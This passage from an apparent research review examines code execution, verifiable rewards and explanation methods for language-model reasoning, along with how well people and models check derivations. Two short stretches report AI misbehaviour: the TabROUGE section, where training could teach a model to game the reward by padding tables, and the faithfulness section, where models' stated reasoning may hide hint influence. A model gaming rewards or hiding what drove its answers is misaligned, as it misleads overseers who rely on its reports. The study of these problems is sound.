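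where C means that the program returns the right answer when executed, e is how often the model's simulation gets such a program wrong, and r is how often the simulation reaches the right answer despite a faulty program. The first term was 33.08% and the second 1.61%. So when a program was correct, the models worked out its result correctly only about a third of the time. When it was faulty, they rescued the answer about 3% of the time.

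The interpreter could run algorithms the model had not written, because it had access to libraries such as SciPy and PuLP. PuLP passes optimization problems to a dedicated solver. A program can call that solver in a line or two, but a model simulating the program would have to reproduce the solver's whole search in text. The six NP-hard tasks and the three arithmetic tasks accounted for about three-quarters of the extra correct answers. Tong and colleagues do not report how many programs relied on a solver.

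Tong and colleagues also argue that code loses no useful information compared with prose, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their proof treats prose as code plus irrelevant variation in wording, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. In an experiment, they translated programs into prose and gave the translations to models along with the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with a translated program and 56.5% with its own original prose. They found no significant difference between translated and original prose in their main test. But when they varied the number of examples given to the translator, the translations scored lower than the original prose every time, by between 4.5 and 13.3 points. Either the translation loses information or the programs lacked it to begin with.

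Just over half of the executed programs still failed. Of the failures the researchers classified, 70.4% ran to completion but returned a wrong answer, 11.6% crashed, 9.3% had syntax errors and 8.7% ran out of time. Most of the remaining mistakes were therefore in the programs, so a more reliable interpreter would not have prevented them.

The ten tasks on which every model scored zero by every route are suspicious because they include sorting, which Python does with a single function. A mismatch in the expected answer format could explain the zeros better than a failure of reasoning, though the paper does not discuss this possibility. Even without those tasks, execution succeeds only about 54% of the time.

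The 31-point gap between simulating and executing code was measured on small and older models, and it should shrink as models get better at simulation. On a subset of 350 instances, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% by simulation and 54.0% by execution, a gap of less than 13 points between the last two. Even that gap may be too high, because the execution score covers only 324 answers and falls to 50.0% if the missing 26 count as failures. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 (52.7% in prose, 73.4% by simulation and 77.5% by execution) are not comparable with each other, because they cover 330, 158 and 138 answers respectively, and the missing answers may have been to harder questions.

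Execution probably still helps today's much stronger models on large enough inputs. In the main experiment, its advantage grew as the problems got harder.

### Standard models with code against reasoning models

Reasoning models are expensive to train and run. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a standard model with an interpreter could do as well. The paper compared four standard models with reasoning models from the same families, such as DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1.

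CodeAdapt lets a standard language model alternate between prose and Python for up to ten turns, without changing the model's weights. The prompt also includes two worked examples that the model produces itself. To create them, the model attempts five practice problems six times each. The system then tests each of the best attempts as an example for the other four problems and keeps the two that help most.

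The scores below are averages over the four pairs. They are percentages of correct answers, except for the creativity score, which measures how much the model's chosen words differ from one another.

| Task | Chain-of-thought | Code, no examples | CodeAdapt | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Collie (writing under constraints) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
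| MuSR (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Creativity (choosing unrelated words) | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Typos (correcting spelling) | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

CodeAdapt did better than the reasoning models on six tasks, tied on Zebra and did much worse on AIME. Three of the four standard models using CodeAdapt beat their reasoning counterparts overall; DeepSeek V3, for example, averaged 67.2 against R1's 54.7. CodeAdapt used 10% to 81% fewer tokens.

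The interpreter alone accounts for little of the improvement. Without examples, it lowered the average score on four of the eight tasks. Qwen 3 30B fell from 94.7 to 37.9 on Countdown and from 75.1 to 48.4 on correcting typos. Examples without code also helped little, raising DeepSeek V3's average over the eight tasks from 44.7 to 50.1, whereas examples and code together raised it to 70.1. The models apparently needed to see when code was worth using. The reasoning models had neither examples nor an interpreter, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with the same help.

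Some of the gains also have little to do with computing an answer. On MuSR, Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely wrote code, yet it scored 60.6 with CodeAdapt, compared with 54.2 with chain-of-thought. On the writing tasks, code can work like a contract, checking text that the model wrote without it. In one example, the model had to write a paragraph whose sentences ended with given words. It drafted the paragraph, ran a program that found a sentence with the wrong ending, and corrected that sentence.

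The AIME result, 71.8 against 48.8, is the clearest case in which long reasoning in prose did better. Finding the right approach is a large part of such problems, and running code doesn't do this for the model. Code can still do well on them after training, as THINC-4B scored 86.0% on the 2026 AIME. Stein and colleagues found that program-of-thought was slightly worse than prose on tasks with little to compute, which is why PIPS chooses between the two. Only one method gave the right answer on about a quarter of questions, and PIPS picked that method for 65.3% of them.

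### When prose and program agree

A system can also use both a chain of thought and a program, then compare their answers. Self-consistency can need as many as 40 chains of thought, which often repeat the same reasoning with slightly different wording. The method in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) alternates between chains of thought and programs, and its simplest versions stop as soon as one of each agree. The two tend to contain different errors. For example, a chain of thought might include 53 − 35 = 8, while a program might divide where it should take a remainder.

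Across five sets of mathematical, financial and table questions, two samples were enough for 78.6% of the problems. The method needed 9.3 times fewer samples than ordinary self-consistency, and Saparkhan and colleagues also report higher accuracy.

The decision to stop depends on an estimate of whether an answer is "safe". When the chain of thought and the program agreed, the answer was safe between 99.1% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, a chain of thought matched the program's answer about 77% of the time when that answer was safe and 0.5% of the time when it was not, so a match is strong evidence that the answer is safe.

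But a safe answer can still be wrong, because Saparkhan and colleagues also call a wrong answer safe if the full set of samples would have produced a wrong answer too. If the model misreads the question about Roth's average "with Honda", the chain of thought and the program can agree on 88.7, and that answer counts as safe if most further samples share the misreading. The 99% figures mean that stopping early loses almost no accuracy compared with taking all 40 samples.

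### Rewarding executed steps

During reinforcement learning, Hwang and colleagues rewarded THINC only for its final answer, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A spurious program that reaches the correct answer therefore gets the same reward as a sound one. Executed steps produce intermediate results, which a training method can also score.

*TabROUGE*, the formula in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards*, scores the table that each operation produces. It writes the table out as text, in the form "header is value", and computes

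`reward = LCS(question, table text) / length of table text`

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. A table earns a high score by keeping words from the question and little else.

For the question "How many points did Roth average with hb - honda?", the correct derivation ends in a table that reads "average points is 103.6". Two of the table's four words, "average" and "points", appear in the question, but in the opposite order, so only one counts and the reward is 0.25. A derivation that omitted the filter and ended in "average points is 48.8" would also score 0.25. The reward depends on which words remain in the table after each step and doesn't measure whether the calculation was right. It can favour the correct derivation only if the tables from earlier steps score higher.

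Even so, the signal seems useful. Most of the experiments involve no training. The system uses the reward to choose between attempts and to decide when to stop, and shows it to the model after each step. Accuracy rose by an average of 26.7 points across six models and three benchmarks. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, gained less, between 4 and 9 points with one of the two methods tested.

A preliminary experiment then used the reward to train Qwen3-8B. The model attempted each question several times, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

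| Benchmark | No reward | Reward used without training | Reward used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 32.7% | 55.6% | 77.6% |
| MMQA | 25.3% | 44.3% | 58.2% |
| MMTU | 37.0% | 52.2% | 41.3% |

Training helped on the first two benchmarks, but on MMTU it did worse than using the reward without training. The researchers attribute this to a shorter training run on MMTU, where large tables exhausted the available memory. Unlike selection, training also risks teaching a model to add columns that repeat words from the question. Dividing by the length of the table discourages this, and the researchers found only one attempt that gained from such columns. But their audit covered attempts by models that had not trained on the reward, so it provides little evidence of what a longer training run might teach.

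*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) returns to typed modules with contracts. Many of its ten modules do jobs similar to those in Forethought, which Bhat also led. The method, PLVR, uses about 100 examples with known answers to learn a program that combines the modules, without changing the base model's weights.

The system searches for a program backwards from the required output. If the output must be a list of function calls, the system finds the modules that produce one and looks up the inputs they need. Those inputs become the required output of the layer before. It repeats this for four layers, until the question supplies all the inputs the program needs. The system then runs the candidates on an example and ranks them, first by the number of type errors and then by how far their values are from the correct answer. It keeps eight partial programs at each layer. Bhat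 calls this "symbolic backpropagation", after the method that trains neural networks.

Even with type rules, the search space remains very large. Bhat estimates that there are about 10²⁷ well-typed programs of four layers, and the search scored roughly 14,400 of them. To measure what the scoring contributed, he compared the search with random choices that obeyed the same type rules.

| | Guided search | Random choices |
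|---|---|---|
| Programs compared | 213 | 64 |
| Best accuracy | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Median accuracy | 65.6% | 17.5% |
| Programs at 70% or better | 45% | 2% |

In MURMUR, random choices within the grammar accounted for most of the measured gain. The contrast makes sense because any true and interesting sentence would do for MURMUR, whereas each of these tasks has a particular correct result. But the medians exaggerate the value of guidance, because the search kept the 213 programs after scoring thousands, while the 64 random programs went through no such selection. The best programs from the two groups, which are the ones a user would run, differ by only five points.

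Bhat tested the method on the three customer-service domains of τ²-Bench and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. These are the results for the four base models with complete scores:

| Base model | Average alone | Average with PLVR | LiveCodeBench alone | LiveCodeBench with PLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 21.6 | 63.9 | 28.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.2 | 78.4 | 48.8 | 85.0 |
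| Muse Glimmer 30B | 61.4 | 80.6 | 67.9 | 85.0 |
| Inkling 975B | 53.9 | 83.1 | 35.4 | 82.5 |

Claude Opus 5 averaged 75.0 on the same tests, and INTELLECT-3, a 106B model trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 49.9. Neither used modules, and Bhat concedes that a frontier model with comparable support would be a fairer comparison.

The LiveCodeBench scores with PLVR are nearly the same for every base model, even though the models range from 12 billion to 975 billion parameters. This is probably because one of the modules, a fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 27B, writes the code in every case. Bhat does not report how that model scores on its own, so these results can't separate the value of the learned program from the value of adding a good coding model.

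## How well people and models can check a derivation

Rerunning a derivation catches errors in computation, but somebody still has to notice a missing filter or a wrong column. In their survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) call the assessment of explanations underexplored. The most detailed test on tables is of Plan-of-SQLs (POS), which runs a plain-language plan as a series of small SQL queries.

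### What a reader of Plan-of-SQLs sees

The main example in the POS paper, by Nguyen and colleagues, is a table of ten games that the Kentucky Wildcats football team played in 1947. The statement to check is that the Wildcats kept their opponents scoreless in four games. The plan has three steps:

1. Sort the rows by the opponents' points.
2. Keep the rows where the opponents' points are 0.
3. Return TRUE if four rows remain, and FALSE otherwise.

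Each query runs on the table that the previous step produced. The reader sees a plain-language description of each step, along with the table it ran on. Yellow marks the rows and columns that the step used, and green marks the cells that met its condition. The software traces rows by numbering them before each query and checking which numbers remain afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues hide the SQL from the reader because they found that it tended to overwhelm people. *SQLucid* (2024), an earlier system for explaining queries, started from a similar finding, citing a study in which students easily got lost in long queries.

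Nguyen and colleagues compared POS with three other methods. Text-to-SQL shows the reader one query for the whole question. DATER and Chain-of-Table both use a language model to select part of the table and give the final answer. Both correctly answered TRUE for the Wildcats table, but the rows they highlighted don't support that answer because they include a game in which the opponents scored 7 points.

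### Predicting an answer and judging it

In the user study, 32 computer science students each chose which kind of explanation to see and worked through ten examples, with the option of doing more sessions. They gave 800 responses, about 200 per method. For each example, they saw the table, the statement and the explanation, but not the answer, and predicted whether the system would return true or false.

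GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did the same task, as well as a second one in which they saw the system's answer and judged whether it was correct. The table gives the share of correct responses on TabFact, a set of true and false statements about Wikipedia tables, with the range across the three models.

| Explanation | Students predicting the answer | GPT models predicting the answer | GPT models judging correctness |
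|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 83.7% | 65.7–75.2% | 49.9–56.0% |
| DATER | 86.5% | 73.6–80.0% | 55.4–71.0% |
| Chain-of-Table | 84.3% | 76.5–80.0% | 60.4–67.3% |
| POS | 93.0% | 81.6–85.3% | 72.1–76.7% |

The students' 93.0% accuracy shows little more than that POS explanations are easy to read. The last step of a POS plan states the rule for the answer, so the reader only has to apply it to the rows on the screen. Guessing would give 50%. The students also chose their own method, so the four groups may have differed in skill or interest. The 6.5-point lead over DATER is only about twice its standard error when every response is treated as independent, and the true error is probably larger because each student gave at least ten responses.

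No student judged whether an answer was correct, but the three GPT models did, and they were right 72% to 77% of the time. POS was right on 82.7% of TabFact statements with GPT-4o mini and 78.3% with GPT-3.5, so if the judged answers were typical, approving every answer would have been more accurate than any of the GPT models' judgments. Two open models did slightly better, at 80.0% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 78.5% (Llama 3.1 405B), but neither clearly improved on approving every answer.

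A single accuracy score also doesn't show how many errors a judge catches. Suppose 17 out of 100 answers are wrong. A judge that catches 10 of them but rejects 20 of the right answers scores 73%. So does a judge that catches none and rejects 10 right answers. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), a small study of answers about document images, reports results for right and wrong answers separately. Using the system's visual explanations, 17 people recognised 88% of the correct predictions and 91% of the incorrect ones. Finding an answer on a page is simpler than checking a multi-step calculation, but the POS results should be broken down the same way.

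The judges did better on WikiTableQuestions, which contains questions instead of statements. POS answered only 59.3% of these correctly with GPT-4o mini, and the GPT models correctly judged 72% to 74% of its answers, so they were detecting some errors. With two of the three models, though, DATER's explanations worked about as well as POS's.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for people in such studies, because the two made the same prediction from a POS explanation up to 90.6% of the time. But two independent judges who were right 93% and 91% of the time would agree on about 85% of true-or-false questions. The people and models were also predicting answers, so their agreement doesn't show that people would judge correctness as the models did. All of the model judges are old, and current models would probably catch more errors.

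### Which parts of the explanation help

To find out what made POS explanations useful, Nguyen and colleagues removed one part at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers again. They also measured how often each version of the system was right.

| Version | Judge right, TabFact | Judge right, WikiTableQuestions | System right, TabFact | System right, WikiTableQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
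| Full POS | 76.74% | 71.93% | 82.70% | 59.32% |
| Steps may combine conditions | 76.65% | 71.74% | 78.11% | 50.02% |
| No plan in plain language | 67.96% | 66.20% | 77.90% | 48.27% |
| Model transforms the tables instead of SQL | 64.19% | 66.54% | 79.84% | 27.05% |

On TabFact, removing SQL execution lowered the model judge's score by 12.55 points, while removing the limit of one condition per step lowered it by 0.09. Small steps therefore made almost no difference to the model's checking, although they helped the system reach the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues maintain that small steps matter for human readers, which is plausible, but they did not test this. The limit is also not strict, since one worked example in their prompt uses two conditions in a step, selecting the rows where the name is "bob" or "charlie".

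Each version gave different answers, so the judge checked a different set each time. This matters most in the bottom row, where the version without SQL got only 27% of WikiTableQuestions right. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 73%, more than the 66.5% that GPT-4o mini scored as the judge. The drop in the judge's score therefore doesn't by itself show that the explanations were worse.

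### Accuracy and cost

DATER, Chain-of-Table and Binder are hybrids that use programs for some of the work and a language model for the rest. Binder, for example, writes SQL that can call a language model. POS was slightly more accurate than DATER in all four comparisons below, but it came first only on WikiTableQuestions with GPT-4o mini. Binder and Chain-of-Table beat it in the other three, with the better of the two ahead by 2 to 5 points. The last column gives model calls per question on WikiTableQuestions.

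| Method | TabFact, GPT-3.5 | WikiTableQuestions, GPT-3.5 | TabFact, GPT-4o mini | WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o mini | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 70.5% | 51.8% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 65.4% | 53.5% | – | – | 1 |
| Text-to-SQL | 64.7% | 52.9% | – | – | 1 |
| DATER | 78.0% | 52.8% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 100 |
| Binder | 79.2% | 56.7% | 84.6% | 58.9% | 50 |
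| Chain-of-Table | 80.2% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 55.6% | up to 25 |
| POS | 78.3% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 59.3% | 4 |

The hybrid methods need so many calls largely because they combine repeated samples, which POS does not do. POS beat chain-of-thought by 13 points on TabFact but by only about one point on WikiTableQuestions. Both models are far behind current ones, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the two test sets may have leaked into training data, so the gaps are weak evidence of how POS compares with free-form prompting today.

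With GPT-4o mini, POS was more accurate when it planned one step at a time, using the latest table, than when it wrote the whole plan in advance. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 83.5% on TabFact and from 48.9% to 59.3% on WikiTableQuestions.

### How far the claim of faithfulness holds

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. Nguyen and colleagues claim that POS "guarantees 100% faithfulness" and hides no step of the reasoning, because the SQL behind the displayed steps produces the answer. They also concede that no AI system is entirely interpretable.

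The claim holds for the execution, since step 3 would have returned FALSE if step 2 had kept three of the Wildcats' games instead of four. But when a query fails to run, POS falls back on asking the language model for the answer directly. This happened for 3.16% of TabFact statements and 13.58% of WikiTableQuestions questions. Those answers have no derivation, but the published accuracy includes them. Nguyen and colleagues also traced each error to either the plan or the fallback. If these error figures and the fallback rates come from the same runs with GPT-4o mini, the fallback was right only about 27% of the time on WikiTableQuestions. A reader therefore needs to know which answers came from the fallback.

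POS can also write longer answers by giving its final table to a language model, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations are then no longer fully faithful. Hiding the SQL is a smaller problem, since their error analysis found no case in which the translation into SQL caused a wrong answer.

The largest gap in the explanation is that it doesn't show why the model chose the steps in its plan. With GPT-4o mini, planning caused 95.4% of the errors on TabFact and 75.5% on WikiTableQuestions. The planner often leaves out a condition. In one example, the plan for a statement about a particular golfer never checks the player's name, so POS returns TRUE for a false statement. The explanation accurately describes each step of this incorrect calculation.

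### Whether a chain of thought produced the answer

Written reasoning lacks even an executable module's guarantee that the steps shown are the steps run, because a model can write down a step and then ignore it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

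Researchers usually test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by interfering with that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four standard ways to do this: asking for the answer before any reasoning, inserting a mistake, rewording the steps, and replacing them with meaningless filler. If inserting a mistake in a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

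Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, intervened on models' internal activations instead. They gave two small models lists of invented facts and asked questions that required chaining two to six facts and naming each intermediate result. For each named result, they ran the model again with one fact changed, so that the step gave a different name and led to a different, known answer. They then copied the activations for the new name into the original run without changing its text. If the answer switched to the one the changed step implied, the model must have been using the step.

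Qwen3-4B's answer switched in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same activations at a random position. Altering the activations for the underlying fact switched the answer only 83% of the time, so 76.9% is close to the most this method could detect. Qwen3-4B evidently used most of its stated steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less often. Its answer switched in 54.8% of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones.

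The usual test, which edits the text of a step, gave a higher figure of 88.2% for Qwen3-4B. The gap between the two tests was 11.4 points on matched items and 20 points on the easiest questions. Text editing may therefore make reasoning look more faithful than it is. But the tests also differ because an edit is visible to the model in the text, while a change to the activations is not. The questions were simple lookups with a required format for each step, and the researchers included only runs that reached the right answer, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary reasoning.

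A reader may not be able to tell which steps of a solution matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut off solutions to mathematics problems after each step, had the model finish 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences look equally important because both say that the model may have made an error and should look for it. The first did not change the probability of reaching the original answer, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions were better than a simple baseline at finding such steps, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements.

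With long reasoning switched on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses had a better-than-even chance of a correct answer from the first step onwards, up from 24% without it. A later step such as 5 + 6 = 11 may still be essential, but it leaves that probability unchanged if the model was already certain to take it.

In a derivation, `avg` certainly used the table from `filter_eq`, because the program passed it along. But the derivation can hide why the model chose those modules. *CRoS* (2026) tests for this kind of hidden influence. It takes questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, the test checks whether its chain of thought mentions that the hint played a part, and counts how often it does. A derivation has no place to record such an influence. If someone asks for Roth's average with Honda and adds "I think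 it was 88.7", the model might choose the looser filter to match, and the derivation would show the filter but not the reason for it.

Dividing prose into smaller steps doesn't make it executable. In *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to check claims in "atomic" steps, such as finding the relevant cells and then doing a calculation. With only 350 training examples, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 63.1% to 85.7% on finance tables, matching GPT-4o with chain-of-thought. But the model wrote every result as text, so a reader would have to redo the arithmetic or translate the steps into code to check them.

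### People looking for errors

Layout affects how well people check reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to check worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, and nine of the ten contained a planted error.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
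|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Prose in separate, highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code with a list of variables | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

A student could have scored 90% in the first column by calling every solution incorrect, so finding the wrong step is the better measure. Pseudo-code scored 14 points higher than plain prose, but prose in highlighted steps did almost as well, and the differences among the three interactive formats were not statistically significant. The gain seems to come more from separating the steps and making values easy to trace than from code. The code was for display only, so the study doesn't show what execution adds. The paper also reports the same overall test result for accuracy, wrong steps and time, so its statistics need rechecking.

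Real data analysis is harder to check, because the method itself may be unsuitable. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales staff plain-language accounts of analyses that Llama 3.1 70B had written and run. As in POS, the readers did not see the code. The researchers corrected the accounts by hand where necessary, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered the best performers a bonus. The ten participants in the first survey still missed serious flaws, and every flaw went unnoticed by at least one of them.

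One task was to find the sales gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. A second survey, with 18 new participants, divided the AI's accounts into labelled steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps caught the flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternative methods for each step. On other tasks the alternatives seemed to help, but the groups were too small to show whether they help overall.

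The participants were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions. Although they worked in marketing, most did not object when an analysis of sales peaks ignored the season. That is a bad sign for POS, whose planner often leaves out conditions. A plan that never checks the golfer's name has no faulty step, so the reader has to compare the whole plan with the statement to notice the omission.

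People who can read code often check it lightly too. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of the researchers surveyed said they ran AI-written code to see whether it worked, 22.5% inspected its output and 19.4% read the code. Only 7.5% compared the output with a known result, and 2.8% used a set of tests. Running the code would expose a crash, but it would not expose a missing filter, because the code can still run without it.

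A record of intermediate results suits the way careful analysts work. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes an earlier study in which 22 participants frequently switched between an intermediate value and the code that produced it. POS gives its readers the tables but not the code, which may suit people who don't know SQL better than those who do. Time also limits how much people can check. One participant in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024) tried to verify everything the AI produced, but said this was not always feasible.

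Expertise doesn't lead to one way of working, either. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people with varying knowledge of SQL. The participants trusted the language model but differed widely in how much of the debugging they gave it, and some withheld context to limit its role.

It is still unknown whether people who know SQL notice when a query runs but returns the wrong result. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) could not answer this from its own data, and proposes planting such queries and counting how many of them users catch before accepting them. The same experiment would work for POS, where the obvious errors to plant are plans that omit a condition. It would also need a fair number of correct plans, to measure how often readers wrongly reject them.

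## Translating free-form reasoning into checkable steps afterwards

People often miss errors when they check reasoning by eye, and fixed modules limit what a system can answer. Several recent systems try to avoid both problems by having a model reason in prose and a second process translate each step into a form that software can check. The model can then attempt any question, but the check is unreliable if the translation is inaccurate.

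### One wrong sum

Suppose a sponsor keeps any rider who averages more than 102 points a season and drops the rest. A model is asked whether hb - honda would keep Roth. It lists his five season totals, adds them to get 508, divides by five to get 101.6 and answers no. The correct total is 518, so the average is 103.6 and the answer should be yes.

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, sort the steps of such an argument into four types, each with its own check. Applied to this example, their scheme gives:

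| Step in prose | Formal version | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Roth scored 10, 108, 158, 190 and 52 points. | ASSUME points = [10, 108, 158, 190, 52] | A model compares this with the facts in the question. | Pass |
| 2. That makes 508 points. | COMPUTE total = sum(points), stated as 508 | Code runs the sum and gets 518. | Fail |
| 3. The average is 101.6. | COMPUTE average = total / 5, stated as 101.6 | Code divides 508 by 5. | Pass |
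| 4. That is not above 102, so the team drops him. | DEDUCE from step 3 and the sponsor's rule | A model judges whether the claim follows. | Pass |
| 5. The answer is no. | CONCLUDE | A model judges whether the answer follows from the earlier claims. | Pass |

Code also confirms that each step relies only on given facts and earlier steps. Step 3 passes because its check starts from 508, the result of step 2. The failure report therefore points to the step where the error first occurred, and the model can revise its reasoning from there.

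The prompt that Zhong and colleagues print for competition mathematics requires the model to number its steps, keep them as small as possible and list the premises of each one. The prose is therefore only partly free-form, and the model has done much of the segmenting before the translator starts.

### Separating the question from the reasoning

A translator that sees a finished argument may hide its errors. It could write 518 where the prose has 508, or leave out a rule that the prose violates. VeryTrace therefore uses two stages. One model reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints, such as a cell that a robot must never enter. Another model then uses this list and the prose to write the formal steps.

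The separation is incomplete, because the second prompt instructs the translator to add to the list any assumption that appears only in the prose. If the prose had included the assumption that sponsors ignore a rider's first season, the translator would have added it to the list that the system uses to check ASSUME steps.

Using the two stages instead of a single-stage translation raised accuracy from 88.4% to 94.7% on robot-planning tasks and by one problem out of 30 on AIME. On CLUTRR, which asks how the people in a short story are related, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 69.3%.

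The share of the checking that code can do depends heavily on the subject. A language model does the rest and also handles all the DEDUCE steps.

| Test | Constraint checks done by code | Calculation checks done by code |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.8% | 80.7% |
| Robot planning, small worlds | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| Robot planning, large worlds | 35.6% | 71.2% |
| CLUTRR | 0.8% | 2.8% |

On CLUTRR, then, VeryTrace is almost entirely one model call checking the output of another. Zhong and colleagues also replaced all the constraint and calculation checks done in code with model judgments. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME (a difference of two problems) and from 82% to 77% in large planning worlds, but only from 69.4% to 67.9% on CLUTRR.

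The fairest test of the whole system uses Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking for both reasoning and checking. The comparison method, Chain-of-Verification, has the model write and answer its own checking questions.

| Test | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| CLUTRR | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

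VeryTrace has a clear advantage only in planning, where code can track the robot's position and test it against the constraints. The gains with weaker reasoning models are harder to interpret, because the stronger Qwen model still did the translating and checking. The system allows five rounds of repair and then returns the latest answer even if no version has passed, so a user needs to see whether the answer passed.

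### When a well-typed trace counts as a proof

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) starts from the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches logical propositions with types and proofs with programs. A program that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q is a proof that P implies Q, so checking the program's types checks the proof. Lean relies on the same principle.

Perrier's own types express far less. They record that a value is a number and what its unit is, such as dollars or a count, and addition requires matching units. They cannot express that Roth's points add up to 518. A well-typed trace in this system therefore shows that the operations use compatible types and units, which is much weaker than proving the answer is right.

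The typing also happens during generation. GPT-5 writes each solution as a small program with premises, operations and an answer. Software then links these into a graph and accepts the solution if a path leads from the premises to the answer and enough steps satisfy their rules. The relaxed setting requires 30% of steps to satisfy their rules, and the strict setting requires 80%. The strict setting also requires valid units in 80% of operations and consistent numbers.

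In one of Perrier's examples, a wrong label causes a false alarm. Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the question asks for his total. GPT-5 labels the 500 as dollars but the 60 as a count. Its program correctly computes 500 − 60 = 440 and 500 + 440 = 940, but the strict setting rejects it for subtracting a count from dollars. The reasoning was sound and only the label was wrong, since the question says $60, but Perrier presents this as the unit check catching invalid reasoning.

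Another of the examples could produce a false pass. A bush has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones, so the total is 6 × 20 + 67 = 187. All three numbers have the unit "count", so a program that added 6 + 20 + 67 and answered 93 would also pass the type check.

### What a pass and a failure mean

A pass means the translated version is internally consistent. It supports the original reasoning only if the translation matches the prose and any judgments the model made in the process were right. A failure can come from bad reasoning, a bad translation or a step that the formal language cannot express.

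Two of the systems have enough published data to compare their mistakes. Zhong and colleagues ran VeryTrace's checker on the part of ProcessBench drawn from GSM8K's school-level problems. ProcessBench is a set of mathematics solutions with known errors. The figures for Perrier's system follow from his counts of accepted and rejected GSM8K solutions.

| Checker | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
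|---|---|---|
| VeryTrace | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| Typed Chain-of-Thought, relaxed | 17.1% | 32.9% |
| Typed Chain-of-Thought, strict | 9.8% | 38.2% |

The comparison is rough because "wrong" refers to the reasoning in the first row and to the final answer in the other two. Perrier's counts also cover 1,200 solutions, although three attempts at each of 199 questions should give 597. Still, the strict setting evidently rejects many good solutions.

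The chance that a rejected solution is actually wrong depends on how often the model makes mistakes. About half of the ProcessBench solutions contained an error, but a strong model makes far fewer mistakes on problems like these. Suppose 50 of 1,000 solutions are wrong. At VeryTrace's rates, the checker would reject 45 of those and 108 of the 950 correct ones, so about seven in ten rejections would be false alarms. Acceptances would be much more trustworthy, since only about 5 of the 847 accepted solutions would be wrong. When the model is reliable, a rejection is therefore a reason to recheck the solution, and repairing it automatically risks spoiling a correct answer.

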